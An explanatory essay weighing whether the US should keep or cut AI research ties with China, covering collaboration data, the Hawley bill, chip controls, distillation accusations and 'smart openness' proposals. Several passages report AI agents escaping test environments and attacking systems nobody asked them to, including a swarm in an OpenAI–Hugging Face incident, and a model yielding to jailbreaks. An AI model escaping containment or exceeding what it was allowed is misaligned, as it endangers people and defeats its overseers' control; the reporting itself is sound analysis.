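# Whether to cut or keep AI research ties with a rival, and how shared safety standards could last

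## What AI research ties with a rival are, and why they are disputed

The United States and China are each other's most frequent foreign partners in AI research. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, a study of more than 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers, found that the two countries have led the field since 2000 in impact, novelty, productivity and workforce. They are also economic and military rivals, and both governments now regard AI as a source of national power. Since about 2017, officials and scholars have argued over whether the two countries' researchers should keep working together. They disagree about which country gains an advantage from joint work and about how it affects safety. The safety questions are whether joint work makes AI systems less likely to fail or do harm, and whether it lets each side see what the other is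 building.

### Terms

Coupling means keeping or building research ties, so that each side partly depends on, and can partly see, the other's AI work. For example, Google opened an AI laboratory in China in December 2017 to draw on Chinese talent, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Technological Entanglement?* noted at the time. Disentangling, which many writers call decoupling, means deliberately reducing such ties. The US government did this when it curbed private American investment in Chinese AI start-ups, one of several measures in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Most real policies fall somewhere between the two. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* calls the present state of science as a whole "selective, albeit growing, decoupling".

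*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, the parties acknowledge a shared view or agree on a goal, then each pursues it separately. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU affirmed common aims for AI without setting up any joint work. In collaboration, the parties do the work jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they tested models together. The difference matters between rivals because two governments can adopt the same rule without their engineers visiting each other's laboratories. Joint work brings people, code and machines into contact, which gives each side opportunities to learn about the other but also creates a risk of leaks.

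Verification and validation, or V&V, are engineering checks on a system. Suppose a navy orders software to pick out warships in aerial photographs, and the contract allows one error in a hundred on an agreed set of test pictures. Verification checks whether the software meets that specification, while validation checks whether it does what the navy needs in real conditions, such as fog, a crowded harbour or a tired operator. Software can pass the first check and fail the second if the contract left out a condition such as fog. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US standards agency for an international standard on AI testing, takes essentially these definitions from an older standard on quality management. It cautions that engineers generally cannot prove mathematically that a large AI model meets a specification, and that tests of such models often yield only "tendencies or likelihoods".

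Compliance verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. The familiar examples come from arms control. The Open Skies Treaty, for instance, allows member countries to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. In AI, parties might similarly agree to limit compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, and let inspectors visit data centres to confirm how much hardware is there.

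Both engineers and diplomats shorten these phrases to "verification", which invites confusion. Bucknall and colleagues note that they use the word more broadly than its established technical sense, to cover checks on international agreements as well as formal proofs about software. In V&V, the examiners are usually developers or buyers, who have good reason to want the truth about the system. In compliance verification, an outsider sees only what the other side permits and has to allow for cheating. Progress on one kind of check need not bring progress on the other, since the navy in the example could test its software perfectly and still give a rival no evidence that it was keeping a promise not to connect the software to a missile.

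The last term is explainability, the degree to which people can find out why an AI system produced a given output. If the navy's software is explainable and marks a fishing boat as a warship, an engineer can discover that it was reacting to the shape of the wake. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses "explainability" only for how a system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it did so and what the result means to the user. In everyday use, "explainability" covers both. Large models do poorly on both because they are so complex that individual outputs are hard to trace.

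### The ties, by type

Joint papers are the easiest tie to count. Researchers in the United States and China co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in the decade to early 2025, more than any other pair of countries, according to data from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory cited in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry*. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, counted 9,660 joint papers in 2021 alone, about five times as many as in 2010. The second-highest pair, the United States and Britain, produced 3,560.

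These totals depend on which publications are included and what is classed as AI. US government statisticians counted only 13,631 joint articles from 2003 to 2022 in NCSES's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023). The Georgetown group also warns, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics*, that its sources miss many Chinese-language publications. The ranking is more reliable than any of the totals, because the American-Chinese pair comes first in all three counts.

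A newer count covers only leading research. *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, by Knight for WIRED, found 141 collaborations between American and Chinese institutions at the 2025 meeting of the leading machine-learning conference, up from 134 among 4,497 papers the year before. Their share of all papers fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent. Direct collaboration is therefore a small part of either country's research at this level. It may also be past its peak. One analysis of publication records, reported by The Wire China, found that joint AI work peaked in 2019, although the Emerging Technology Observatory found a rise of about 3 per cent from 2020 to 2021.

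Safety research is a small part of all AI research, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*. Bucknall and colleagues found that in this field too China is American researchers' largest foreign partner, a place it took from Britain in 2017, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* lists 11,829 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organisation and 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one. Over those years annual output grew by 66 per cent in the United States and by 365 per cent in China. American articles averaged 48 citations and Chinese articles 36. Cutting ties with China would therefore mean cutting off the second-largest body of AI safety research in the world.

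Company laboratories are an older tie and probably a deeper one. Bill Gates set up Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which add shortcuts between a neural network's layers so that engineers can train networks with far more of them. Developers around the world adopted the idea. The laboratory also trained much of China's AI profession. By 2019 it had 7,000 alumni, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In race to dominate AI, US researchers debate collaboration with China*. It is hard to say which country gained more from the laboratory.

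By the end of 2017 the Chinese companies Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime were also setting up laboratories or research partnerships in the United States, the Jamestown Foundation reported, and investors based in China had put $19 billion into American technology companies across 641 deals in five and a half years. In 2018 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced partnerships with iFlytek and with SenseTime, which is now under US sanctions. The Hoover Institution cites these partnerships as an example of continuing cooperation.

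Students and staff carry knowledge that never appears in a paper, such as which methods failed and who is good at what. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* notes that American companies and institutions rely heavily on people from China. By some measures, foreign nationals of all origins made up more than half of the top AI talent in the United States in 2019. Migration is an unusual tie because Chinese graduates strengthen whichever country they work in, and those who go home often keep in touch with former colleagues.

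Open models can connect researchers in rival countries who have never met. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. Meta's Llama models figured in more than 100 papers by Chinese institutions at the 2025 conference, and Alibaba's Qwen models in more than 60 by American authors, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" worldwide. China brought in new export controls on AI in 2026, but Wagner and Lindblad judge in *AI Safety in China* that these do not end open release. Banning joint authorship or refusing visas does not stop researchers from using a rival's open models. But an American who uses Qwen learns how the model behaves and very little about what Alibaba plans to build next.

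Official talks are the most limited tie. AI was first included on the agenda of a meeting between the two presidents in 2023, and the governments held their first dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. They have resumed discussing AI since the summits of 2026, and Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, sees encouraging signs that the two sides are coming to agree on the importance of safety. Unofficial talks have gone on longer. In Track II dialogues, scholars and former officials discuss policy without speaking for their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run a privately funded one on AI since October 2019. It had held twelve rounds when China Focus published *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Its most tangible product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of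 AI terms side by side. This is a modest result, but an agreement is unlikely to work if the two sides mean different things by a term in it, such as "verification".

### How the dispute began

For decades, American policymakers mostly thought scientific exchange with China was good for American science. The Quincy Institute says this view lasted until the mid-2010s. In AI, the shift came in 2017. In July, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan called for "military-civil fusion", in which research institutes, universities, companies and military units would share resources so that civilian advances could serve national defence. In December, the US National Security Strategy named China a strategic competitor.

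Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave the problem its name when she wrote in CNAS's *Tech entanglement* (2018) that the American and Chinese AI sectors were "entangled". They sometimes competed and sometimes collaborated, and both countries benefited. But some of the Chinese partners had military connections, and the Pentagon worried that American firms were helping to modernise China's armed forces or extend its surveillance of its own citizens. Kania's *Technological entanglement* (2018) treats this as a "dual-use dilemma". AI researchers usually share their work openly, and the same method can sort holiday photographs or find military targets. The Chinese party-state had shown that it could draw private companies and academic research into its defence effort in ways outsiders could not easily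 see, so an American professor who knew exactly who a co-author was might still not know who would use their results.

Kania counted the openness of American research among the country's main advantages because it attracted talented people from all over the world, and she did not conclude that the ties should be cut. Her position became more specific in 2019, after reports that academics at Microsoft Research Asia had written papers on methods with uses in surveillance with researchers affiliated with China's National University of Defense Technology. Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated that China had sent about 500 military scientists to American universities since 2007. Kania told The Christian Science Monitor that anything involving the Chinese military should be "a bright red line". In the same interview, she opposed export controls on algorithms and called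 blunt measures against the exchange of expertise counterproductive.

The usual argument for cooperation is strongest for safety research. In a 2019 policy brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie and Kania described a trade-off that has shaped the debate ever since. Great powers that work together on AI safety and security can lower the risk of accidents and of miscalculation between them. But the same work may make machine learning more reliable, and so help a competitor field AI-enabled military systems sooner and more effectively.

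How much the second effect matters depends on why a military holds a system back. If a rival's commanders keep an image-recognition system out of service because it fails too often, joint safety research that fixes the failures gives them a working weapon sooner. If they would field the system anyway, the same research prevents an accident and does little to speed up deployment. Imbrie and Kania left open how much weight different countries give to reliability when they put weapons into service, so their brief does not settle which effect is larger. They still favoured "selective, pragmatic, and carefully calibrated engagement". A companion article, CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, suggests that discussions of testing, verification and validation could eventually extend to contacts between armed forces, which tend to assume the worst about one another's capabilities.

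Three positions have since formed around this trade-off. Advocates of restriction hold that joint research mainly helps China catch up and arm itself, and that the United States should cut ties, at least wherever AI has military uses. Advocates of coupling answer that broad cuts make the United States lose talent and insight into Chinese research. They would keep exchange as the default, as in the "smart openness" of Simon (2026), with safeguards only around clearly defined sensitive fields. Advocates of selective cooperation would let the two countries compete on capability but work together, or exchange information, on a short list of safety topics whose results would be of little use to a rival in building weapons.

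## The case for restricting collaboration

Four arguments support restriction. Joint work may pass know-how to a state whose civilian research feeds its armed forces. Helping a rival make its AI safer may let its military use that AI sooner. A lead in AI may give the leading country time to spend on safety. And if nobody can check a rival's conduct, the rival may take the benefits of cooperation and break its promises. These arguments call for different policies. Concern about know-how is a reason to end joint research, while wanting a longer lead is mainly a reason to withhold chips. Some people who want tighter chip controls also want more contact between safety researchers.

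### Know-how and the Chinese military

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, set up in 2023, has pressed the argument about know-how hardest. In a September 2024 report on university ties, written with the House education committee, it counted about 8,800 papers that drew on US Defense Department funding and had co-authors at Chinese institutions. More than 2,000 had co-authors linked to China's defence research and industry. The papers cover many fields besides AI. The committee complained that American taxpayers were paying for work that helped China modernise its forces.

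Supporters of restrictions fear that collaboration could help a rival's military indirectly. Suppose an American professor works with a colleague at a Chinese university on getting several drones to share one map, and the colleague picks up unpublished know-how along with the method. The Chinese government later asks the university to help with a military project, and the university would find it hard to refuse.

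Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, drew the broadest conclusion from this. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model, Hawley introduced a bill to separate the two countries' AI sectors. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), published by his office, he said that money and data flowing into Chinese AI were "dollars and data that will ultimately be used against the United States".

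The U.S. Senate bill *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would forbid American citizens, companies and universities from doing AI research with any Chinese university, laboratory or company, or with a Chinese citizen working for one. The ban would apply whether or not the institution has military links. Americans could not send information about AI research to China or receive it from there, and a separate ban would cover imports and exports of AI technology. The bill's definition of AI would cover almost any software that helps someone make a decision. Organisations would face fines of up to $100 million and individuals up to $1 million. Offenders would also lose their federal grants and contracts and be barred from federal funding for five years. An American professor could still work with a Chinese student at an American university who was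 not also working for a Chinese institution, but anyone in the United States who downloaded Alibaba's Qwen model would probably break the import ban.

In July 2026 the bill was still with the Senate Judiciary Committee, without amendments, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025). The bill's critics share Hawley's aim of keeping the United States ahead. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that such a sweeping break could stifle American innovation and weaken the country's technical position.

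The best evidence that Chinese civilian AI reaches the armed forces comes from military purchases. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that develops the Claude models, reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is acquiring commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This supports the last step of the argument, from civilian laboratory to army, but does not show that joint research gave DeepSeek its abilities. The House committee's count has a similar gap, because a co-authored paper shows contact but not which side learned more. The argument is strongest when the Chinese partner is a military institution, because it is then clear who will use the results. Kania drew a red line at such partnerships in 2019 but opposed broader cuts.

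### Safer systems and earlier deployment

Imbrie and Kania weighed the risk that safety research would help a competitor put weapons into service sooner. Advocates of restriction can cite that risk as a reason to avoid joint safety work altogether. Hawley's bill would prohibit such work because its ban covers all AI research, whether a joint project aims to prevent accidents or find targets.

Suppose a navy has a drone that loses its way on one flight in ten. Its commanders allow only 100 flights a year, all in exercises, and ten drones go astray. Foreign researchers then help cut the failure rate to one flight in fifty. The commanders now trust the drone and order 1,000 flights a year, many of them close to another country's ships. The researchers have made each flight five times safer, but the region is more dangerous because the navy flies more missions and twenty drones go astray each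 year instead of ten.

The example assumes that commanders are waiting for a more reliable drone, but the PLA may not be. Anthropic itself warns that a government controlling a model with a new military capability could field it "in weeks, not years". If so, doubts about reliability are not holding Chinese forces back much, and withholding safety research would delay them little.

The argument also fits some kinds of safety research much better than others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Helping Chinese developers close that gap would hinder criminals and terrorists but do little to help a drone pilot. Someone can therefore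 accept the argument as it applies to navigation software but reject it for safeguards against misuse.

### A lead as time for safety

In a paper published in May 2026, Anthropic argues that the United States should secure a lead in AI of 12 to 24 months by 2028. When two countries are level, the company says, their developers feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and their governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but believes they go best when the United States has a large advantage.

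Four months later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tied that lead to a call for American developers to slow down. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that as recently as January 2026 Amodei had thought this impossible, because autocracies would carry on regardless. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

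The essay proposes a three-step plan to slow progress in capabilities without halting it. First, each leading AI company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei believes democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China, according to Bauschard's (2026) critical commentary, *The Race to What?*. If they slow by more, Chinese projects could overtake them. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", for two reasons. First, developers associated with the Chinese Communist Party would take risks with the control of AI that American companies are trying to avoid. Second, even if nothing went wrong,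 China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Amodei therefore asked Washington to end sales of powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wrote that these measures, if done well, would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

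The essay treats restrictions such as chip controls as part of its safety plan, alongside a slowdown, because a larger lead over China would let American companies slow down for longer. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". If the lead is six months, American companies can give up at most six months before China catches up, which is much less than Amodei wants. With a lead of 18 months, they could spend a year on safety and still be six months ahead.

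But restrictions will not improve safety if American companies use the time gained from a longer lead to move even faster. They compete with one another as well as with China, and Anthropic has little reason to slow down on its own if OpenAI and Google will not. The middle step of Amodei's plan is therefore an agreement among companies in democracies, but he concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. In an earlier essay that Futurism quoted, he also describes building AI carefully as "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead.

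Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but questions what a "lead" means. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and drones, and it is unclear how a few months' advantage in models would turn into military domination. A very large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to human-level general AI, in order to act before the advantage became permanent.

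Beijing's Commerce Ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony", Stan reported. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models and would profit from limits on them. That is true and a good reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, but it does not make the argument wrong. Another of the newspaper's experts, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, raised the harder problem that Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation, yet wants to hold China back in the meantime. Anthropic expects a large lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing, but Beijing's first reaction gave no sign that it was preparing to bargain.

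### Promises that nobody can check

If two countries promise to slow down and only one does, the other gains months of progress. That possibility gives even people who would like an agreement with China a reason to distrust one. The press, the courts or disgruntled employees would probably expose a broken American promise, but advocates of restriction doubt that a Chinese one would come out.

Amodei calls outside evaluators inside AI companies the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. To give the same assurance, DeepSeek or Alibaba would have to open its training process to outsiders Washington trusted, which is a lot to ask of a company its government regards as strategic. Amodei's essay accordingly favours coordination with authoritarian governments only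 "to the extent this is possible". In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In December he backed a pause in frontier model development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

The historian Hal Brands took a similar position in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He argued that if the United States is thinking of pausing or slowing its own AI, it must also get serious about ensuring that China holds back in return.

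Anthropic cites Chinese companies' evasion of American rules as evidence of bad faith. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China. DeepSeek reportedly trained its latest model, as of May 2026, on chips that American companies may not sell to China. These cases show that smuggling is profitable and takes time to detect, which matters for verifying compliance. But Washington imposed the chip rules without China's agreement. A company that evades a rival's embargo might still keep to an agreement that its own government had signed and wanted to enforce.

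The argument is also narrower than the others. It is a reason to be wary of mutual promises, such as a joint limit on compute, but not of work in which neither side promises anything, such as publishing a method for testing models.

### What American restrictions stop

Chip controls do the most to carry out Amodei's strategy. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, although it has changed the limits several times. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to these chips and tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. A government can control chips more easily than ideas because few companies can make the chips and the servers that hold them are bulky. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI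 chip designer, would produce only 4 per cent as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026.

A shortage of chips limits how large a model a Chinese company can train and how many customers it can serve, but the company's staff can still read American papers and write new ones with American colleagues. Chinese companies could also rent restricted American chips, because American export law covered the sale of a chip but not remote use of it. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on such chips in South-East Asian data centres. The Commerce Department began to address rented overseas computing in November 2026.

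Limits on people and money restrict joint research more directly. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 bars entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion, though it exempts undergraduates. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 denies federal research awards to scientists who take part in "malign" recruitment programmes run by China and certain other countries. These measures keep some people out of American laboratories and make others choose between foreign and federal support, but an American professor with private funding can generally still write an AI paper with a colleague in Beijing.

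The House committee has also influenced universities without any new law. In 2024, under pressure from the committee, Georgia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, announced they were leaving joint institutes in Shenzhen. In January 2025 the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, with which it had run a joint institute for almost two decades. Closing an institute ends the regular teaching and shared laboratories through which unwritten knowledge spreads, though individual professors can keep writing to each other.

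Restrictions are poorly suited to conferences and journals, whose purpose is to make results public. In May 2019, after the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large publisher of computing research, barred the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. Chinese scientists protested, and the IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Reviewers see a paper only a few months before it is published, so the ban would have protected very little knowledge.

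### The distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without access to the stronger model's weights. Developers often do this legitimately, for instance to make a smaller, cheaper version of their own model. The agencies accept that the technique is useful but object to its unauthorised use on an industrial scale. They allege that since at least late 2024 the six companies have extracted billions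 of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Some of the requests were for the models' step-by-step reasoning, which can teach a weaker model how to work through a problem as well as what to answer.

The companies allegedly got access through cloud providers, through resellers that hide who the customer is, and through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, that it has greatly shortened their development times and cut their costs, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

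China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation "groundless in fact and without basis in law", and the dispute broke out shortly before planned talks between the two governments, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The companies alleging distillation compete with those they accuse, but here three government agencies support them and describe the methods in some detail.

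Even if all the allegations are true, they support access controls much more directly than limits on research ties, because a company needs only an account to distil a model. It can do so without a co-author, a visiting student or a joint institute. American companies can check who their customers are, watch for suspicious patterns of questions and share warnings with one another. Anthropic went further in September 2025, when it barred companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China. The trade in disguised accounts suggests that such measures are hard to enforce, but ending joint papers would not close those accounts.

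### Beijing's reasons for restriction

China also restricts ties, for reasons similar to those of American advocates of restriction. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal confidential information about the country's progress, and that American authorities might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations, as many in China believe happened when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request in 2018. The guidance cuts off conversations at conferences and company visits, which chip controls do not restrict.

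Chinese companies also worry about the security of American software. Alibaba reportedly barred its employees from using Claude at work after a reported finding that Claude contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system or take data from it. An engineer who uses a foreign AI model to write software may show it much of the company's code, so even an unproven suspicion can be enough for a ban. Under Anthropic's rules, Alibaba's employees should not have had access to Claude.

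## The case for staying coupled

The House committee's count of joint papers shows what China may have gained from American science. In the Quincy Institute's November 2025 paper, Denis Simon and Caroline Wagner call that account highly skewed because it leaves out what the United States gained. Advocates of coupling say that contact lets each side get warning of accidents, see what the other is doing and build trust that nobody can create during a crisis. They also say that open science has served the leading country well. Among these advocates, Simon and Wagner want to save joint research, while Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University mainly wants experts and officials to keep talking.

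### Accidents that cross borders

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, software that carries out tasks by itself. The agent escapes its test environment and breaks into an American power company's computers. The Chinese engineers know that their test has gone wrong, but American officials see only an intrusion from China into their country's electricity supply and may have a few hours to decide how to respond. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, warns that governments may increasingly read system failures as "hostile intent". A phone call between engineers who already know each other might clear up the misunderstanding, if officials on both sides believe them.

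Something similar has already happened within the United States. The OpenAI agent in the Hugging Face incident had escaped from a test, and *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the defenders contained it with help from an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Hawley's bill would probably have made it illegal for an American company to download that model. But because the model was published, the defenders could use it without a Chinese co-author or a diplomatic channel.

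A criminal in any country can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so strict safeguards on American models achieve little if a Chinese open model of similar ability can be used for the same crime. The DeepSeek model that did badly in the US government's jailbreaking test endangers Americans as well as Chinese people. Washington therefore has a direct interest in how Chinese developers test and protect their models.

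These risks are a good reason to exchange warnings and safety methods, but a much weaker reason to write joint papers on, say, image recognition. Advocates of coupling need other arguments for that kind of work.

### What each side can see

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defended dialogue with China as a form of "self-preservation" at an Asia Society event in July (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu said it shows Washington where Chinese AI is going, how it is getting there and what has failed. Other former officials responsible for China policy agreed that even dialogue for its own sake would serve American security.

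Simon and Wagner say the same of joint research. They write that scientists who work together notice new methods and the movement of talented people early, and that this unclassified knowledge "many times outperforms" what intelligence agencies collect, though they do not measure this. They add that if ties are cut, Chinese scientists can still read American papers, but American scientists lose their early view of Chinese work, more of which now appears in Chinese-language journals.

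How much a contact can reveal depends on their job. A professor in Shanghai can explain which research problems Chinese laboratories find hard, but probably does not know what DeepSeek will release next spring. Company engineers know more but have more reason to keep quiet, and Beijing's travel guidance makes them harder to meet.

Chu's argument for the talks also gives Chinese officials who read it good reason to say less in them, because Chu wanted Washington to understand Chinese vulnerabilities and spoke of how to "exploit" them. Visibility makes both countries safer when it lets them rule out an attack or learn from a failure, but not when one of them is looking for weak points.

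### Smart openness

For decades the United States gained from open science because it was where ambitious scientists wanted to work. Simon and Wagner cite a 2020 analysis by the US patent office, which found that nearly one in five American patents in AI and biomedicine had a Chinese-born co-author. In AI, for example, Microsoft's Beijing laboratory produced deep residual networks.

Simon and Wagner think the United States now has more to gain from joint research because China has caught up. Papers with a Chinese author make up almost 30 per cent of the world's scientific output, nearly twice the American share. China also depends less on foreign help. More than 35 per cent of its papers had a foreign co-author in 2000, but fewer than 18 per cent did in 2023. Its science kept improving as it worked less with Americans, which suggests to them that Washington has exaggerated how much China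 gains from the ties.

This evidence is stronger for science in general than for AI. Most of the paper's examples of successful joint work come from medicine, earthquake monitoring and manufacturing. The patent figure shows the value of Chinese immigrants at least as much as the value of partners in China, and a country could welcome the immigrants while restricting the partnerships.

The paper's practical proposal, "smart openness", builds on the science agreement that the two governments renewed in December 2024. It would sort research into green, amber and red lists. Researchers could work together freely on green subjects, such as earthquakes, but not on red ones, such as hypersonic weapons and the most advanced chip-making. Most AI research would be amber, meaning joint work could go ahead under safeguards, although AI ethics might be green and software for choosing military targets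 would be red.

Suppose a professor in Illinois and a colleague in Shanghai want to train delivery robots by trial and error. Under the proposed rules, their universities would list everyone involved, the funding and the expected results in a secure register. Because the subject is classed as amber, a panel of experts would examine the project, and the professor could not draw any grant money until it had a registration number. The two teams would keep their code on a protected system that records who has opened it. Before they published, an independent reviewer would have about two weeks to flag sensitive details. The professor would also be entitled to time with the Shanghai robots in proportion to the access the Shanghai team got in Illinois, and the project could not go ahead without this reciprocity.

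Security agencies, science agencies and universities would review the lists every year and could relax or tighten them. Patent disputes would go to a panel of American, Chinese and neutral experts.

Simon and Wagner expect critics to say that the register would show foreign spies where to look. They answer that it would be classified and that each user would see only part of it. But they also want professors and university staff to fill it in, and few of these people have security clearances. They respond to the complaint that reviews would severely slow research by saying that a two-week limit is better than today's unclear rules and arbitrary delays. That seems right, provided the reviewers keep to the limit.

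The safeguards are weakest against the loss that advocates of restriction fear most, which is the know-how visitors gain in the laboratory. Removing a paragraph from a paper does not remove what a visitor learned over six months about which methods fail. If that know-how would help a drone programme, the only sure protection is to put the subject on the red list. The system therefore depends on how well officials draw the lists. This is hard in AI, where the same training method may steer a delivery robot or a weapon.

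### Locks on nuclear weapons

Advocates of coupling often cite a Cold War case in which the United States told its main enemy how to make nuclear weapons harder to misuse. By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, some on aircraft guarded by a single American soldier. A rogue officer, a thief or a panicked ally might have used one without the president's permission. Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, developed a lock, which became known as a permissive action link (PAL), that kept a weapon from detonating until someone entered the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons held in NATO countries.

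An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as disastrous for the United States, so American officials wanted Moscow to have such locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The United States shared mainly the idea. A Soviet engineer who heard that a weapon could have a combination lock, with the numbers held by a higher authority, could design one without seeing an American warhead or showing anyone a Soviet one. Soviet weapons later had their own locks, though it is hard to know how much the American disclosure contributed.

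Later locks were much more complicated. They could disable a weapon after too many wrong attempts, and engineers built them deep into the warhead's electronics so that a thief could not bypass them. Helping another country fit one would have meant discussing the internal design of its warheads and probably revealing something about American ones.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared four American decisions about sharing safety technology in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). The United States shared basic technology with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963 and complex technology with Russia between 1994 and 2007. It withheld complex technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003. Ding argues that a government can explain a simple device in general terms, even to an enemy. A complex device requires unwritten know-how that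 specialists have to teach in person, and governments allow that only when the specialists on both sides have built up trust.

American and Russian weapons scientists had that trust by the mid-1990s because their laboratories had begun working directly with each other after the Soviet Union collapsed. American and Chinese laboratories started exchanges in the same decade, but these ended after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

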